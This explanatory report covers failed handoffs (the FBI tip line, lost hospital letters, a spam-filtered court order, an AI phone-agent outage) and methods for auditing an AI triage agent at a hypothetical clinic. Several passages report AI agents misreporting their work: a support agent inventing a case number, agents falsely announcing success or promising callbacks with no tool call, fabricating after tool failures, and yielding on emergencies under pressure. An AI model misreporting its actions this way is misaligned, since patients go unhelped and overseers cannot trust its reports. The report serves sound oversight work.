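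After a briefing by the FBI, the House Oversight Committee noted that nobody had written down what the call taker and the supervisor said to each other. The two later gave differing accounts, according to Jefferson Public Radio (2018), so it is unclear how much the supervisor knew. The committee also noted that the call taker had not asked the standard follow-up questions. The supervisor may have missed whatever the call taker left out, as can happen to a nurse who reads only an agent's summary of a call.

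The line had just over 160 staff and handled about 765,000 calls and 735,000 emailed tips in 2017, according to Senate testimony by the FBI's deputy director (Bowdich, 2018). If 160 people each worked 230 eight-hour days and did nothing else, they had less than 12 minutes for each tip. This workload may explain the questions that were not asked. It explains less well why the case was closed, because the call taker had already taken the time to search the records and talk to her supervisor.

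The Washington Times (2018) reported that the FBI responded by doubling the number of agents who supervise the line and review its tips. More reviewers would catch a similar case only if they read the caller's own account in the tips that staff want to close.

The FBI's rules already covered this call on the day it came in, so not all of the criticism is hindsight, even though the line receives 1.5 million tips a year and most don't precede a shooting. In the terms used earlier, the call met a mandatory trigger, but a person had to apply it.

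### Messages that everyone thought had arrived

In the summer of 2023, staff at Newcastle Hospitals, a group of public hospitals in northern England, told the national health regulator that letters about patients were going out late. According to Newcastle Hospitals' *Patient related documentation*, the hospitals checked that September and found 24,000 documents in their electronic records that might never have gone to patients' GPs, including discharge summaries and clinic letters from the previous five years. Building Better Healthcare's *24,000 patient letters ‘lost’ in NHS trust’s new computer system* reports that most of the consultants had unsent letters in their accounts.

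That headline probably overstates the number of lost letters, because the 24,000 were all the documents under review, including internal ones. The hospitals' comparison makes the problem look too small. They said the documents made up less than 0.3% of all patient contacts, but many contacts may not call for a letter. A better measure would be the share of letters due to GPs that never arrived.

The 24,000 documents were spread over five years, or about 13 a day across a large group of hospitals. A doctor who had written a letter had good reason to think it had been sent, and a GP who didn't know a letter was due had no reason to chase it. The Independent's *Hospital trust blames IT error for losing 24,000 doctors’ letters* reports that consultants had complained for years that the record system was slow and hard to use. Such complaints are easy to dismiss, and they don't reveal that anything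 is missing. The failure to pass on the documents involved ordinary software and the people using it.

In March 2014 a Florida court ordered the Emerald Coast Utilities Authority to pay the other side's legal fees, which could have come to $1 million. The court clerk emailed the order to the authority's law firm, Odom & Barlow, at 7.28pm on 20 March. The firm's server accepted the message without an error, but the lawyers said they didn't learn of the order until the time for an appeal had run out. They asked the court to issue it again so that they could file one.

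The firm's server had a spam filter that permanently deleted suspicious messages without notifying anyone or keeping a log. The filter very likely deleted the order, but without a log nobody could prove it. An IT consultant had warned the firm that the filter was unreliable and suggested alternatives, which the firm turned down to save money. LMICK's *Failure to Risk Manage Spam Email Costs Firm Opportunity to Appeal* quotes the appeal court's 2017 ruling at length. The judges compared the server's acceptance of the email to delivery of a paper copy to a mailbox, and held that the firm's neglect was not excusable.

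The clerk's log was accurate, but it recorded only that one machine had accepted a message from another. If a person had been required to acknowledge the message, somebody could have noticed that no acknowledgement came. As a safeguard, the other side's lawyers had a paralegal check the court's website for new orders every three weeks. This check didn't depend on the email, and the court found that the same habit would have alerted Odom & Barlow in time.

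An AI agent that sorts a clinic's inbox is in the same position as the law firm's filter. If it wrongly closes a patient's message as an advertisement or a duplicate, the patient's email program will still show the message as delivered. Unlike that filter, the agent should at least keep every message it closes, along with its reason for closing it.

### An AI agent that couldn't transfer calls

VOXO, a phone company whose AI agents answer calls for pharmacies, had a fault on the evening of 28 October 2026. For about 45 minutes, some calls to the agents cut off or could not be transferred to pharmacy staff, and calls from the agents failed. Pingoru's *AI Agent calls degraded* (2026), a page that tracks VOXO's status notices, shows that VOXO posted its first notice 58 minutes after the affected period began. Two minutes later, VOXO attributed the fault to an outage at another company that carried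 its calls.

This incident shows how adding an agent can add a point of failure. Calls that didn't use the agent went through normally, so the agent's calls evidently depended on a service that the other calls didn't need. A pharmacy able to send callers straight to staff that evening would have avoided most of the trouble. The incident is weak evidence about AI judgement, because the agents may have made the right decision about every caller.

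Callers whose lines went dead knew at once that the call had failed, but those waiting for a pharmacist they had been promised might have taken longer to realise. VOXO did not report in its notices how many callers were affected or whether anyone rang them back. A pharmacy needs a list of the callers whose transfers failed and what each of them wanted, because one may have needed a refill and another may have taken the wrong dose.

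### Who noticed, and after how long

The times below run from the first lost request or warning until someone who could fix the fault realized it existed.

| Incident | Stage of the break | What failed | Who brought it to light | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optus, emergency calls | Transfer | Network equipment, after human mistakes | Ambulance service | About 13 hours |
| Optus, customers' warnings | Recognition | People | Ambulance service | About 3 hours |
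| FBI tip | Decision | People | FBI, after the shooting | About 6 weeks |
| Newcastle letters | Transfer | Record system and its users | Hospital staff, through the regulator | Up to 5 years |
| Florida court order | Acknowledgement | Spam filter | The law firm | After the deadline to appeal |
| VOXO calls | Transfer | Phone service behind an AI agent | VOXO | Within an hour |

Faults that stopped many calls at once were discovered within hours, while the single misjudged tip and the gradual accumulation of unsent letters took weeks or years to discover. Six cases are too few to establish a rule, but a plausible explanation is that a broken transfer affects everyone who needs it, so complaints arrive together. A misjudged request usually affects one person, who may never learn of the mistake.

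In most of these incidents, someone had noticed part of the problem much earlier. Optus customers had reported it, the law firm's consultant had warned about the filter, and the consultants in Newcastle had complained about their record system. Each warning reached somebody who had a more ordinary explanation for it or a reason to put off the expense. Better detectors would not have helped much there, because the organisation already had a warning and nobody was responsible for checking it.

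### How far the lessons carry over to agents

If Optus had replaced its call centre with an AI agent and given it the same script, the agent would probably have checked for immediate danger and then told callers to restart their phones. A capable model may well know that four phones failing together suggests a network fault, but Chen and colleagues' coding experiments showed that an agent can have all the evidence that it is stuck and still carry on. Whether a person or an AI agent takes the call, any report that someone can't reach emergency services should go straight to the engineers, regardless of the list of known outages.

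An agent could do better than separate workers at noticing that several callers are reporting the same problem. One program can take every call, and a few lines of ordinary code could count the callers who mention 000 and alert an engineer at the second one. That would have warned Optus at 10.47am. But many agents start each conversation with no knowledge of the previous ones, so they would treat the fifth complaint the same way as the first.

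Another advantage of agents is that their messages to a supervisor, or to a second model that checks their work, can be logged word for word. The FBI, by contrast, could not reconstruct a conversation between two people in the same building. Logs make an investigation easier once somebody has a reason to start one.

The FBI's workload problem applies only partly to AI agents. An agent doesn't have to rush even when it handles four thousand tips a day, but the people who receive the tips it passes on still might.

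Automation also removes people who might notice a problem and report it. The letters in Newcastle came to light because staff worried about delays and told the regulator. A receptionist who hears the same odd complaint three times in a morning may mention it to a nurse. A clinic that replaces the receptionist with an AI agent should find another way for such suspicions to reach someone.

### Incidents that nobody investigates

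These incidents all came to light through deaths, a lost appeal, a regulator's questions or a fault large enough for a public notice. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how long silent drops usually last. If half of all drops were discovered within a month and the other half never were, every investigated case would have lasted less than a month. An analyst who averaged those cases would conclude that organisations find their mistakes fairly quickly.

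Because inquiries examine only the failures, they can also make people look worse than they are. Suppose that four customers report each of 16 outages, and that each worker who takes a call has an even chance of passing the report on. On average, at least one worker does so in 15 of the outages, and engineers fix the fault before it becomes news. In the other outage, the inquiry finds that nobody escalated anything. The Optus case can't show whether the company's call centre was like this one or one where staff never escalated reports. To find out, Optus would have to look at how its staff handled reports of smaller faults that never led to an inquiry.

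Failures can also be harder to notice when they are spread over time. Optus lost 455 emergency calls in 14 hours, and Telstra still couldn't see the gap in its figures. If the same number had failed over a year, at a little more than one a day, the ambulance service might have had no cluster of complaints to notice. The example clinic's 20 drops a month are similarly spread out.

The VOXO fault was discovered because it stopped many calls at once, and engineers can test a phone connection. If one of those agents had told a caller with a dangerous drug reaction to wait until Monday, the connection would still have worked and VOXO would have had no fault to announce. Published records of AI incidents will therefore tend to include more failed transfers than bad judgements, even if bad judgements are more common.

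## How to detect a transfer that failed after the agent decided to make it

A clinic can find some silent drops without reading transcripts. A short program can check whether a task appears in the nurses' queue each time the agent decides to hand over a call. The agent's account of the call can't replace this check, because the agent may report a transfer that never happened.

### Promises with no ticket behind them

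In April 2026, Daniel Fisk Bennett, who makes online videos, spent days asking Facebook's AI support agent to change the name on a page. Mitchell (2026) retells the account he gave the broadcaster KIRO 7 in *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer*. When Bennett asked whether the agent was really escalating his case, it said yes and gave a case number. When he asked whether it had misled him, it said it had made up the number and created no ticket. The second answer isn't much better as evidence than the first, since a model may agree with a leading question. Only Meta's ticket records could show whether a ticket existed.

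Tests show that false statements like this are common. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service conversations with eight families of models. The agent falsely announced success in 45% of the failed airline conversations and 48% of the failed retail ones, or about one in ten of all conversations in those two fields. In telecoms, the figure was only 3% of failures. Advani hypothesizes that this was because the simulated customer could check whether the fix had worked, but the tests included only one field where this was possible.

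These rates concern refunds and bookings more than transfers. Advani's labelling program checked only the wording, so it counted "transferring you to a human agent" as an honest admission of failure even if no transfer followed.

*Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the clinic's problem, because it counts "Our team has been notified" as a false claim if the agent made no tool call that would notify anyone. The study gave four small open models 293 requests for later action, such as reminders and callbacks. With no tools and no information about when they would next run, the models made a false claim or an impossible promise in 45.9% of responses. A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, did so in 4.4%, though it also judged its own answers. Only 50 of the 293 requests asked for a callback or an escalation, so the rate for those alone could be quite different.

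An agent with the right tool can still promise an action without making the tool call needed to carry it out. Every model that Tang and colleagues tested sometimes did this.

Sometimes a transfer fails because of the software around the model. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examines 469 wrong runs of commercial models in which no tool call was executed. In 462 of them, the model had written the tool call and its final answer together. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without making the call. If this happened on a clinic's phone line, the caller would hear "A nurse will ring you", but the software would discard the instruction to create the nurse's task.

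The telecoms policy in *τ²-Bench* (2025) requires the agent to call the transfer tool before telling the customer about the transfer, and never to do both at once. A clinic shouldn't rely on the model to follow such a rule. Its software can instead hold back any message promising a nurse until the task system returns a task number.

The task system also has to report its failures clearly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) deliberately broke the tools of four agents that were working with files, databases and web services. Of 2,100 runs, 17.3% ended in a confident wrong answer. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, and 15.3% when it refused access. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) similarly concludes that an agent reports a failure honestly when it is notified of one. The clinic's task system should therefore return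 an explicit error when it can't save a task, never an empty reply that the agent could mistake for success.

### Checks that read only the agent's words

A company may already have a program that reads conversations and reports how often the agent escalates. *SCOPE* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) shows how to build one by turning a written policy into narrow questions for a small model. Under one of the paper's test policies, a support agent must connect the customer to a human if the customer has raised the same unresolved problem at least three times, and must not otherwise.

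The paper prints a version of the program from partway through its automated development. It includes two questions. The first is whether an escalation was due, based on the whole conversation. The second is whether the agent's reply connects the customer with a human, based only on the last reply. The answer to the second is yes if the reply transfers the customer or opens a ticket, but also if it "informs the user that a human agent will contact them".

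The message "A nurse will ring you this morning" would pass this check whether or not a task existed. The check's wording comes from the generated program, not the policy, but stricter wording wouldn't help because the program receives only the conversation. Mazza and Levi weren't trying to verify transfers, and with the strongest of three models, their finished programs judged 95% of these conversations correctly. A clinic that used one of these programs would learn how often its agent promises human contact, but would still have to check the queue to see whether a task existed.

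Callers can't see the queue, and a customer who hears "your payment is recorded" has no way to check that either. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer rang 14 voice systems about utility bills. The customer treated its goal as met in 2,072 calls, but in 1,122 of those (54.2%) the agent had failed at least one requirement. In some of these calls the agent had only left out a required figure, so the rate of false statements was lower. The earlier *VAmoS Bench* (2026) breaks down 27 failures in which the agent announced something the records didn't support. In 14 of them there was no tool evidence for the claim, and in four the claim contradicted a tool's output.

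Benchmarks can also miss failed transfers. Bogavelli and colleagues instruct their simulated caller to hang up once the agent says something like "I'm connecting you now", so the call can't show whether anybody would have answered.

Language models that review the full record, including the tool calls, have had mixed results. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the model used as a judge generally detected false claims, such as an email that mentioned an attached handbook when the agent had attached nothing. Advani's judges did little better than chance. When each method could flag 10% of conversations for review, the best judge found 13% of the false successes, while a simple program trained on word patterns found 72%. Half of the program's flags were false alarms, and it needed retraining for each new field.

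A clinic has an easier task than these judges because it can look up the facts. One of Kaynar and colleagues' checks rejects an agent's answer if none of its main values appears in anything a tool returned. An invented case number would fail such a test. Their checks, together with a second model that supervised the agent's steps, cut confident wrong answers from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%.

Even when the agent really does call a tool, the resulting task can be useless. Tang and colleagues check only that the agent called one of the right tools, so a ticket with the wrong phone number would pass. The clinic's program should read the task back from the nurses' queue and compare its phone number with the one on the call.

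### Following one call through the records

Suppose the caller with the swollen calf rings at 10.00, and the agent decides at 10.04 that a nurse should ring back. The transfer can still fail at several points, and each needs its own safeguard.

The phone system should give every call a unique number as soon as the call connects. If the agent issued the numbers and its program crashed before recording anything, the call could leave no trace, just as the emergency calls that failed on the Optus network were missing from the exchange's data.

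A call may also contain two requests. If the caller asks for a repeat prescription and then mentions the leg, staff may issue the prescription and regard number 4417 as finished. In tests by Meyer and colleagues, agents completed every request in 56.3% of calls with two requests but only 23.8% of those with four, partly because they dropped a confirmed action when the customer raised the next request. Each request needs its own number, such as 4417-1 and 4417-2, but this works only if the agent identifies both requests.

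The agent might also promise a caller a nurse without creating a task. A daily count would reveal this, because the number of requests received must equal the total closed, handed over and pending. On a typical day the example clinic receives about 400 calls, and the agent decides to hand over 36. The table assumes one request per call.

| | Agent's log | Phone system and nurses' queue |
|---|---|---|
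| Received | 400 | 400 |
| Closed by the agent | 364 | 364 |
| Handed over | 36 | 33 |
| Pending | 0 | 2 |
| Unaccounted for | 0 | 1 |

The agent's log balances because it counts every attempted transfer as a success. The second column counts a request as handed over only when a nurse has accepted it, so it reveals the missing caller. The program should compare individual request numbers as well as totals, since one lost request and one duplicate would cancel out in the totals. It should also keep every request pending until there is a recorded reason to close it. If the software closed any call that ended without a task, the caller with the swollen calf would be hidden among the 364.

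A count run only at six in the evening would reveal this caller's failed transfer eight hours late. The program can instead run every few minutes, and one person can be responsible for explaining any gap that remains at the end of the day.

The agent may also create the task correctly, only for the nurses' system to reject it because the date of birth is missing. The message and the reason for the failure should then go to a holding queue, which engineers call a dead-letter queue. If the nurses' system was only briefly unavailable, the software can try again, using the same number so that two attempts don't create two tasks. Somebody has to own this queue and receive an alert when a message has waited more than a few minutes. Otherwise, messages could sit there unseen, as orders did in the unknown queue at the veterans' hospitals.

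If the whole connection to the nurses fails, they may think it is a quiet morning. To catch this, the phone system can send a test request every ten minutes, and a separate program can raise an alarm if the request hasn't reached the nurses' queue within two minutes. The clinic would then know of a complete failure within 12 minutes, whereas VOXO posted its first notice 58 minutes after its fault began. The alarm has to go by another route, such as a text message, or the same fault could block it.

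Regular tests can also reveal a partial failure. If the connection loses 5% of messages at random, about seven of the day's 144 test requests will go missing. The test requests should vary in content, because identical ones won't reveal a fault that affects only certain messages, such as those with an apostrophe in the patient's name. Software can clear most test requests automatically, but a nurse should have to accept at least one per shift, to test whether anyone is watching the queue.

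Suppose request 4417 reaches the queue at 10.05 but both nurses are busy. If no named person has accepted it by 10.20, the software should reopen it and alert a second person, such as the duty doctor. Opening the request on a screen shouldn't count as accepting it.

The second person has to take over the request rather than share it with the first. *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting* (Singh, Thomas and colleagues, 2009) tracked 1,196 alerts about abnormal scans at a US veterans' hospital. The odds that nobody acknowledged an alert were twice as high when it went to two clinicians as when it went to one. A likely reason is that each assumed the other would deal with it.

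A nurse might accept the request at 10.10 and then be called to an emergency. The request needs another deadline for calling the patient, perhaps 11.00, and it should stay open until somebody records what happened. Requests still open at closing time must carry over to the next day, unlike the callbacks that the Social Security Administration cancelled every evening.

The last safeguard is a receipt that lets the caller notice a failed transfer. It might read: "Your request number is 4417. A nurse will ring you by 11.30. If nobody has rung by then, call this number and press 1. If you become breathless or have chest pain, call an ambulance now." The task system should send the receipt, not the language model, so that the caller gets one only if a task exists. Pressing 1 should connect the caller to a person, because the agent may repeat its mistake.

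A caller who was promised a receipt and doesn't get one can notice a failure that every other check has missed, and has a reason to ring back straight away. The promised time should be later than the clinic's own deadlines so that staff normally find the problem first, because by 11.30 a patient with a clot has already waited an hour and a half.

### A protocol for recording acceptance

Clinics and their suppliers mostly have to design such records themselves. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a common format for them. Under CHAP, people and AI agents share a workspace. A program called the coordinator checks every message and adds the accepted ones to a log that nobody is supposed to edit. Each message has a unique identifier, a sender, a recipient and a time.

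In the protocol's example of a support case, entry 2012 assigns a task and entry 2013 records the recipient's acceptance. A recipient can also decline a task. At a change of shift, the outgoing worker proposes a handoff with a note on each open task, and the tasks move only when the incoming worker or team accepts. A clinic could therefore find every request that nobody has taken by searching for assignments without a matching acceptance.

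The coordinator must also update the task and write the log entry as a single step, so that neither can happen without the other. Each entry can include a code calculated from the previous entry, which makes later deletions or changes detectable.

A task in the protocol can have a deadline, but the clinic has to decide what happens when the deadline passes and provide software that does it. The simplest implementations may record acceptance as a general update to the task, which would make the search less reliable. A recorded acceptance shows that somebody took the task, but not that they read it carefully. The protocol was still a draft in June 2026, and Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that it needs trials in several organisations. There is no evidence yet that it reduces the number of lost requests.

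### Results from tracking referrals and test results

Medicine has dealt with a similar problem for longer. When a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, the loop is closed once the specialist has seen the patient and the referring doctor has received the result. In *Closing the Referral Loop*, Patel, Schettini and colleagues (2018) analysed 103,737 attempts to schedule referrals in a large US health system and found a documented, completed appointment for only 34.8%. Some of the other patients may have recovered, changed their minds or gone elsewhere, but without tracking, the referring doctor can't tell them from patients whose referrals were lost.

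Tracing messages to their destination can bring large improvements. In *Improving follow-up of abnormal cancer screens using electronic health records*, Singh, Wilson and colleagues (2009) investigated why many patients with a positive bowel-cancer screening test got no timely response. They found that an incorrect software setting had kept over a third of the positive results from reaching the patients' primary care clinicians. After staff corrected it, the share of patients without timely follow-up fell from 29.9% to 5.4%, and the improvement was still there four months later. The cause was clear, although this was a before-and-after comparison at only one facility.

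Tracking acknowledgements alone is less effective. In the study of abnormal scans, clinicians failed to follow up in time on 7.3% of the alerts they had acknowledged and 9.7% of those they hadn't, a difference that could be due to chance. A clinic that tracks only whether a nurse has accepted each request could therefore miss patients whom nobody has called. The deadline for calling the patient matters at least as much as the deadline for accepting the request.

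### Requests that the agent closed by mistake

These checks find urgent callers cheaply. If the clinic loses 5% of its 900 monthly hand-overs in transfer, the checks would find 45 callers, nine of whom need a clinician that day. At $5 a review, each urgent caller costs $25 to find. Searching the calls the agent kept back would cost about $2,275 per urgent caller, because only one in 455 of those calls is urgent.

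But even if staff recover all 45, the clinic still misses the 20 urgent callers a month whom the agent never decided to hand over. If the agent mistakes the clot for a strained muscle, request 4417 still has a number, a recorded reason for closing and a place in the daily count. No task is missing, so no deadline passes and no alarm sounds. The caller may get a receipt confirming a routine appointment in nine days.

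## How to estimate how many requests were wrongly kept back

The example clinic can count its failed transfers exactly, but it has to estimate how many urgent calls the agent closed by mistake. The true number is 20, out of the 9,100 calls the agent kept back that month. A real clinic wouldn't know that number, but readers can use it here to check how close each method's estimate comes.

### Why reviewing the hand-overs can't reveal the misses

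Nurses judge every call that reaches them, so the clinic soon learns that 180 of its 900 hand-overs were urgent. To calculate sensitivity, it also needs the number of urgent calls that never reached a nurse. If it learns of only one, because that patient complains, it will calculate a sensitivity of 180/181, or 99.4%, when the true figure is 90%.

Medical statisticians call this verification bias. It arises when the patients whose true condition doctors check are mostly those who tested positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 people, and 75 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. It looks normal in the other 400, and only 40 of them have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among the people with biopsies,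 the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if five in 40 people with normal scans have cancer, so do about 50 of the 400. Scaling up the abnormal group in the same way gives about 67 cancers. The scan therefore caught about 67 of 117, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that the people with normal scans who had a biopsy were like those who didn't. It also depends heavily on a few cases. If the biopsies had found one missed cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 87%. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study of a cervical cancer test whose corrected sensitivity was 100%, but would have been 70% with a single missed case.

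Official audits can have the same gap. HHS OIG's *West Virginia Did Not Comply With Intake Screening Assessment and Investigation Requirements* describes how federal inspectors examined the state's child-protection service after news reports about a teenager's death. They drew a random sample of 100 from the 23,759 reports that staff had accepted, and found that the state had followed all its rules in only nine, according to The Inter-Mountain's *Federal audit review finds issues with Justice era child protective services* (2025). Because the sample included only accepted reports, it can't show how many reports staff had wrongly turned away.

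*Florida Department of Children and Families Hotline Case Review* (Costello, 2016) describes how two reviewers read 41 randomly chosen reports that staff at Florida's child-abuse hotline had rejected, and listened to the recordings of those that came by phone. They judged that staff should have accepted six (15%), and they couldn't judge another four. In one case, the caller had good reason to think that somebody would look into the report, because the hotline worker had said she was taking it. The worker then rejected it with a decision copied from another report.

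The review covered only 41 reports, so the true share of wrong rejections could be anywhere from about 6% to 29%. That was still enough to show that Florida had a large problem. A sample of 41 would be too small for the clinic, where only one kept-back call in 455 is a drop. It would have a 91% chance of containing none of the 20 drops.

### Reading a random sample

Lawyers use a similar method when a court orders a company to hand over relevant emails. Searches pick out the likely ones, and the remaining documents, called the "null set", can number in the hundreds of thousands. In an elusion test, reviewers read a random sample of the null set and count the relevant documents the search missed.

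A nurse at the clinic could read 300 of the 9,100 kept-back calls for $1,500, but there is about a 51% chance that the sample would contain none of the 20 calls that were wrongly kept back.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend a simple formula for interpreting a clean result, which they credit to the statistician Hanley. If an event hasn't happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/n. This "rule of three" comes from finding the rate p at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance:

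(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After a clean sample of 300, the rate could still be 1%, or 91 drops in 9,100 calls. The agent would then have handed over 180 of 271 urgent calls, a sensitivity of 66%. Larger samples do better:

| Calls read | Cost | Chance of finding none of the 20 | Drops still possible after a clean result | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | $1,500 | 51% | 91 | 66% |
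| 1,000 | $5,000 | 10% | 27 | 87% |
| 2,400 | $12,000 | 0.2% | 11 | 94% |

A sample of 2,400 would cost $12,000 and would almost certainly include some drops. If it included five, which is about the average, the clinic could conclude that it had between 8 and 40 drops in total and that the agent's sensitivity was between 82% and 96%, which is still a wide range.

Samples of about 2,400 documents are common in legal work. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) traces the number to early projects that wanted to estimate the elusion rate to within two percentage points, which takes 2,399 documents, and calls the later attachment to it an "odd fixation". A margin of two points is wide for the clinic, because 2% of its kept-back calls is 182 calls. An agent that missed half of all urgent calls could have an elusion rate of 2%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns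 that such samples can reveal a major failure but can't guarantee success.

A low elusion rate can still mean that many relevant documents were missed. In the patent case *Deal Genius, LLC v. O2COOL, LLC*, Deal Genius had produced 54 emails and then read a random sample of 2,397 documents from its null set, according to the July 2023 order on FindLaw. Two of them, or 0.08%, were relevant. The court's special master calculated that this rate implied about 530 more relevant documents in the full null set of 662,502, ten times as many as Deal Genius had produced. Because the sample contained only two relevant documents, the true number could have been anywhere from about 70 to 2,000.

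The other side then asked for a search on two people's names, which turned up 28 relevant documents. None had been in the sample, which was so small that even a perfectly random one of that size would have missed all 28 about 89% of the time. The special master nevertheless took their absence as a reason to doubt the test. The clinic can copy the sensible part of this procedure, which is to use each miss to search for others like it. If the sample includes a caller who compared a swollen leg to a tight boot, staff should search the other calls for similar complaints about shoes and socks.

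An estimate from a random sample also depends on the reviewer recognising calls that were wrongly kept back. If a nurse spots only 80% of them, finding none in a sample of 300 means there could be up to 114 in total, instead of 91. The clinic can measure how many nurses catch by secretly mixing known urgent calls into the sample. Nurses should listen to the recordings, because a transcript that says "cough" where the caller said "calf" looks like a routine call.

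### Letting a second model choose what to read

Reading calls at random is expensive because nurses spend most of their time on calls about prescriptions and opening hours. A second model can read all the kept-back calls and rank them by how likely they are to have needed a clinician. If its top 400 contain 16 of the 20 drops, nurses can find those 16 for $2,000, or $125 per drop, compared with about $2,275 per drop when they read at random.

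The clinic should do this every day rather than at the end of the month. Four hundred calls a month is about 16 a day, which one nurse can easily read. She can then ring back anyone who seems to be in danger. With the second check, the clinic would reach 196 of the 200 urgent callers, though some of them several hours late.

But the ranking doesn't show how many drops remain among the other 8,700 calls. To estimate that, someone still has to read a random sample of them. A sample of 300 would miss all four remaining drops 87% of the time, and if it contained no drops, there could still be as many as 87 among the 8,700 calls. With the 16 already found, that would make 103 drops, so the agent's own sensitivity could be as low as 64%. The ranking is therefore an excellent way to find dropped patients, but it barely improves the estimate unless the clinic also reads a large sample of the remaining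 calls.

In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) combined the two methods to audit Ash, a mental health chatbot. Four of the six researchers worked for Ash's maker. The researchers took 20,000 real conversations, half from September 2025 and half from December, and had a language model check each one four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Clinicians then read the flagged conversations that Ash's separate safety classifier had missed and confirmed a risk in 80. Ash itself had given crisis resources in 77 of these, but not in the other three, which all involved self-injury.

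Clinicians also read 600 randomly chosen conversations without seeing the software's verdicts. Six involved suicidal thoughts or self-injury. The model judge had flagged all six, and Ash had given crisis resources in each. By the rule of three, finding no failures in 600 conversations means, with about 95% confidence, that failures occur in at most 0.5% of all conversations.

That 0.5% is a share of all conversations, only about 1% of which involved a risk. Six successes out of six are compatible with a system that fails up to 39% of the people at risk. The audit is still much better evidence than a benchmark, because it used real conversations and included ones the software had not flagged. However, it measured whether users saw a crisis number, not whether they were handed over to a person.

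A second model helps much less if it makes the same errors as the first. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the paper's measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

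Changing supplier may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but in the newer tests, leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as different versions of Google's Gemini did with each other. Leading models shared far fewer errors with small open models, so a cheap, weaker model might be a useful addition. Using a different kind of software may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of automatic judge.

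None of these experiments concerned phone triage, but clinics face a similar danger. If both models misread the boot comparison as being about footwear, the second model will rank that call near the bottom, where nobody looks. Asking the model to explain its ranking may not help. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), when a model judged a medical answer complete and a clinician didn't, the explanation usually gave no sign that the model had detected what was missing. Giving the second model the recording and the patient's record might help more, because it could then use information that was never available to the agent.

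### Planting calls whose answer is known

A seeded case is a test call with a known correct destination. The clinic might have people ring its line and describe 50 urgent problems, then check that all 50 reach the nurses. Even if they all do, the miss rate could still be up to about 6%, by the rule of three. To lower that limit to 1%, the clinic would need 300 calls without a miss.

Seeded cases measure sensitivity directly, so they require far fewer calls than random reading. A random sample of 50 kept-back calls would almost certainly contain no urgent ones, and the clinic would learn very little from it. But the result from seeded calls applies to real callers only if the seeded calls are as difficult as the real ones. The clinic's agent misses 10% of real urgent calls, so it would pass on all 50 equally difficult seeded calls only about once in 200 attempts. If it does pass on all 50,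 the actors probably named the symptom, saying "swollen leg", while the real callers described it indirectly by talking about their boots.

Actors and simulated patients also tend to be too cooperative. To counter this, *SIM-UT* (Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues, 2026) made some simulated users play down their symptoms when testing three health chatbots used on WhatsApp in India, South Africa and Kenya. Local experts compared the simulated users with real conversations. The chatbots often recognised an emergency at first, then backed down when the user made light of it without adding new medical information. One agreed with a user who was 32 weeks pregnant that reduced movement of the baby "can be normal". A test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this failure.

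Repeating each planted call a few times may not reveal that the agent sometimes fails on it. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) looks for prompts that produce no failures in five attempts but do produce some in a longer series. An agent that fails 45% of the time on a given call would have a 5% chance of passing it five times in a row.

The agent and the staff also mustn't be able to recognise the tests. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs Medicare, rates insurers partly by making test calls in foreign languages, for which an interpreter has to be available within eight minutes. The insurer Humana received 3.5 stars out of five on this measure because three calls failed, and it lost a court challenge in October 2025, according to FindLaw's *Humana Inc. v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*.

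In two of those calls, Humana's call centre dropped the line before an interpreter joined. Humana tells its staff to ring real customers back when this happens, but not CMS testers, because CMS doesn't count callbacks. CMS questioned whether Humana knew these calls were tests, though the court assumed it did. This special treatment made the service look worse than it was for customers. A supplier's agent that recognised test calls and handed them all over would make the service look better than it was, and the clinic would see a perfect score. Planted calls should therefore come from ordinary phone numbers at ordinary times, with patient records that look real.

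The best planted calls are based on drops the clinic has already found, with the details and voice changed. This stops the supplier from fixing only the original wording. But these calls can't reveal kinds of drop that nobody has found yet, so the clinic still has to read randomly chosen calls.

### Finding out what happened to the callers

The clinic can also check which callers later rang back, complained or went to hospital. Among the calls from repeat callers in the 72-hour count described earlier, about one in 28 would be a dropped urgent call. Hospital records could narrow the search further. Suppose 12 of the 20 dropped callers go to an emergency department within three days, along with 45 of the 9,080 routine callers, mostly for unrelated reasons. A nurse who reviewed those 57 calls would find that about one in five was a dropped urgent call.

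An emergency visit doesn't prove the agent was wrong, because a person can ring about a prescription on Monday and break a wrist on Tuesday. A nurse has to listen to the call and decide whether it needed a clinician, given what the caller said or would have said if asked. She should make a first judgement before she learns the outcome, because a vague complaint sounds much more alarming to someone who knows the caller had a clot.

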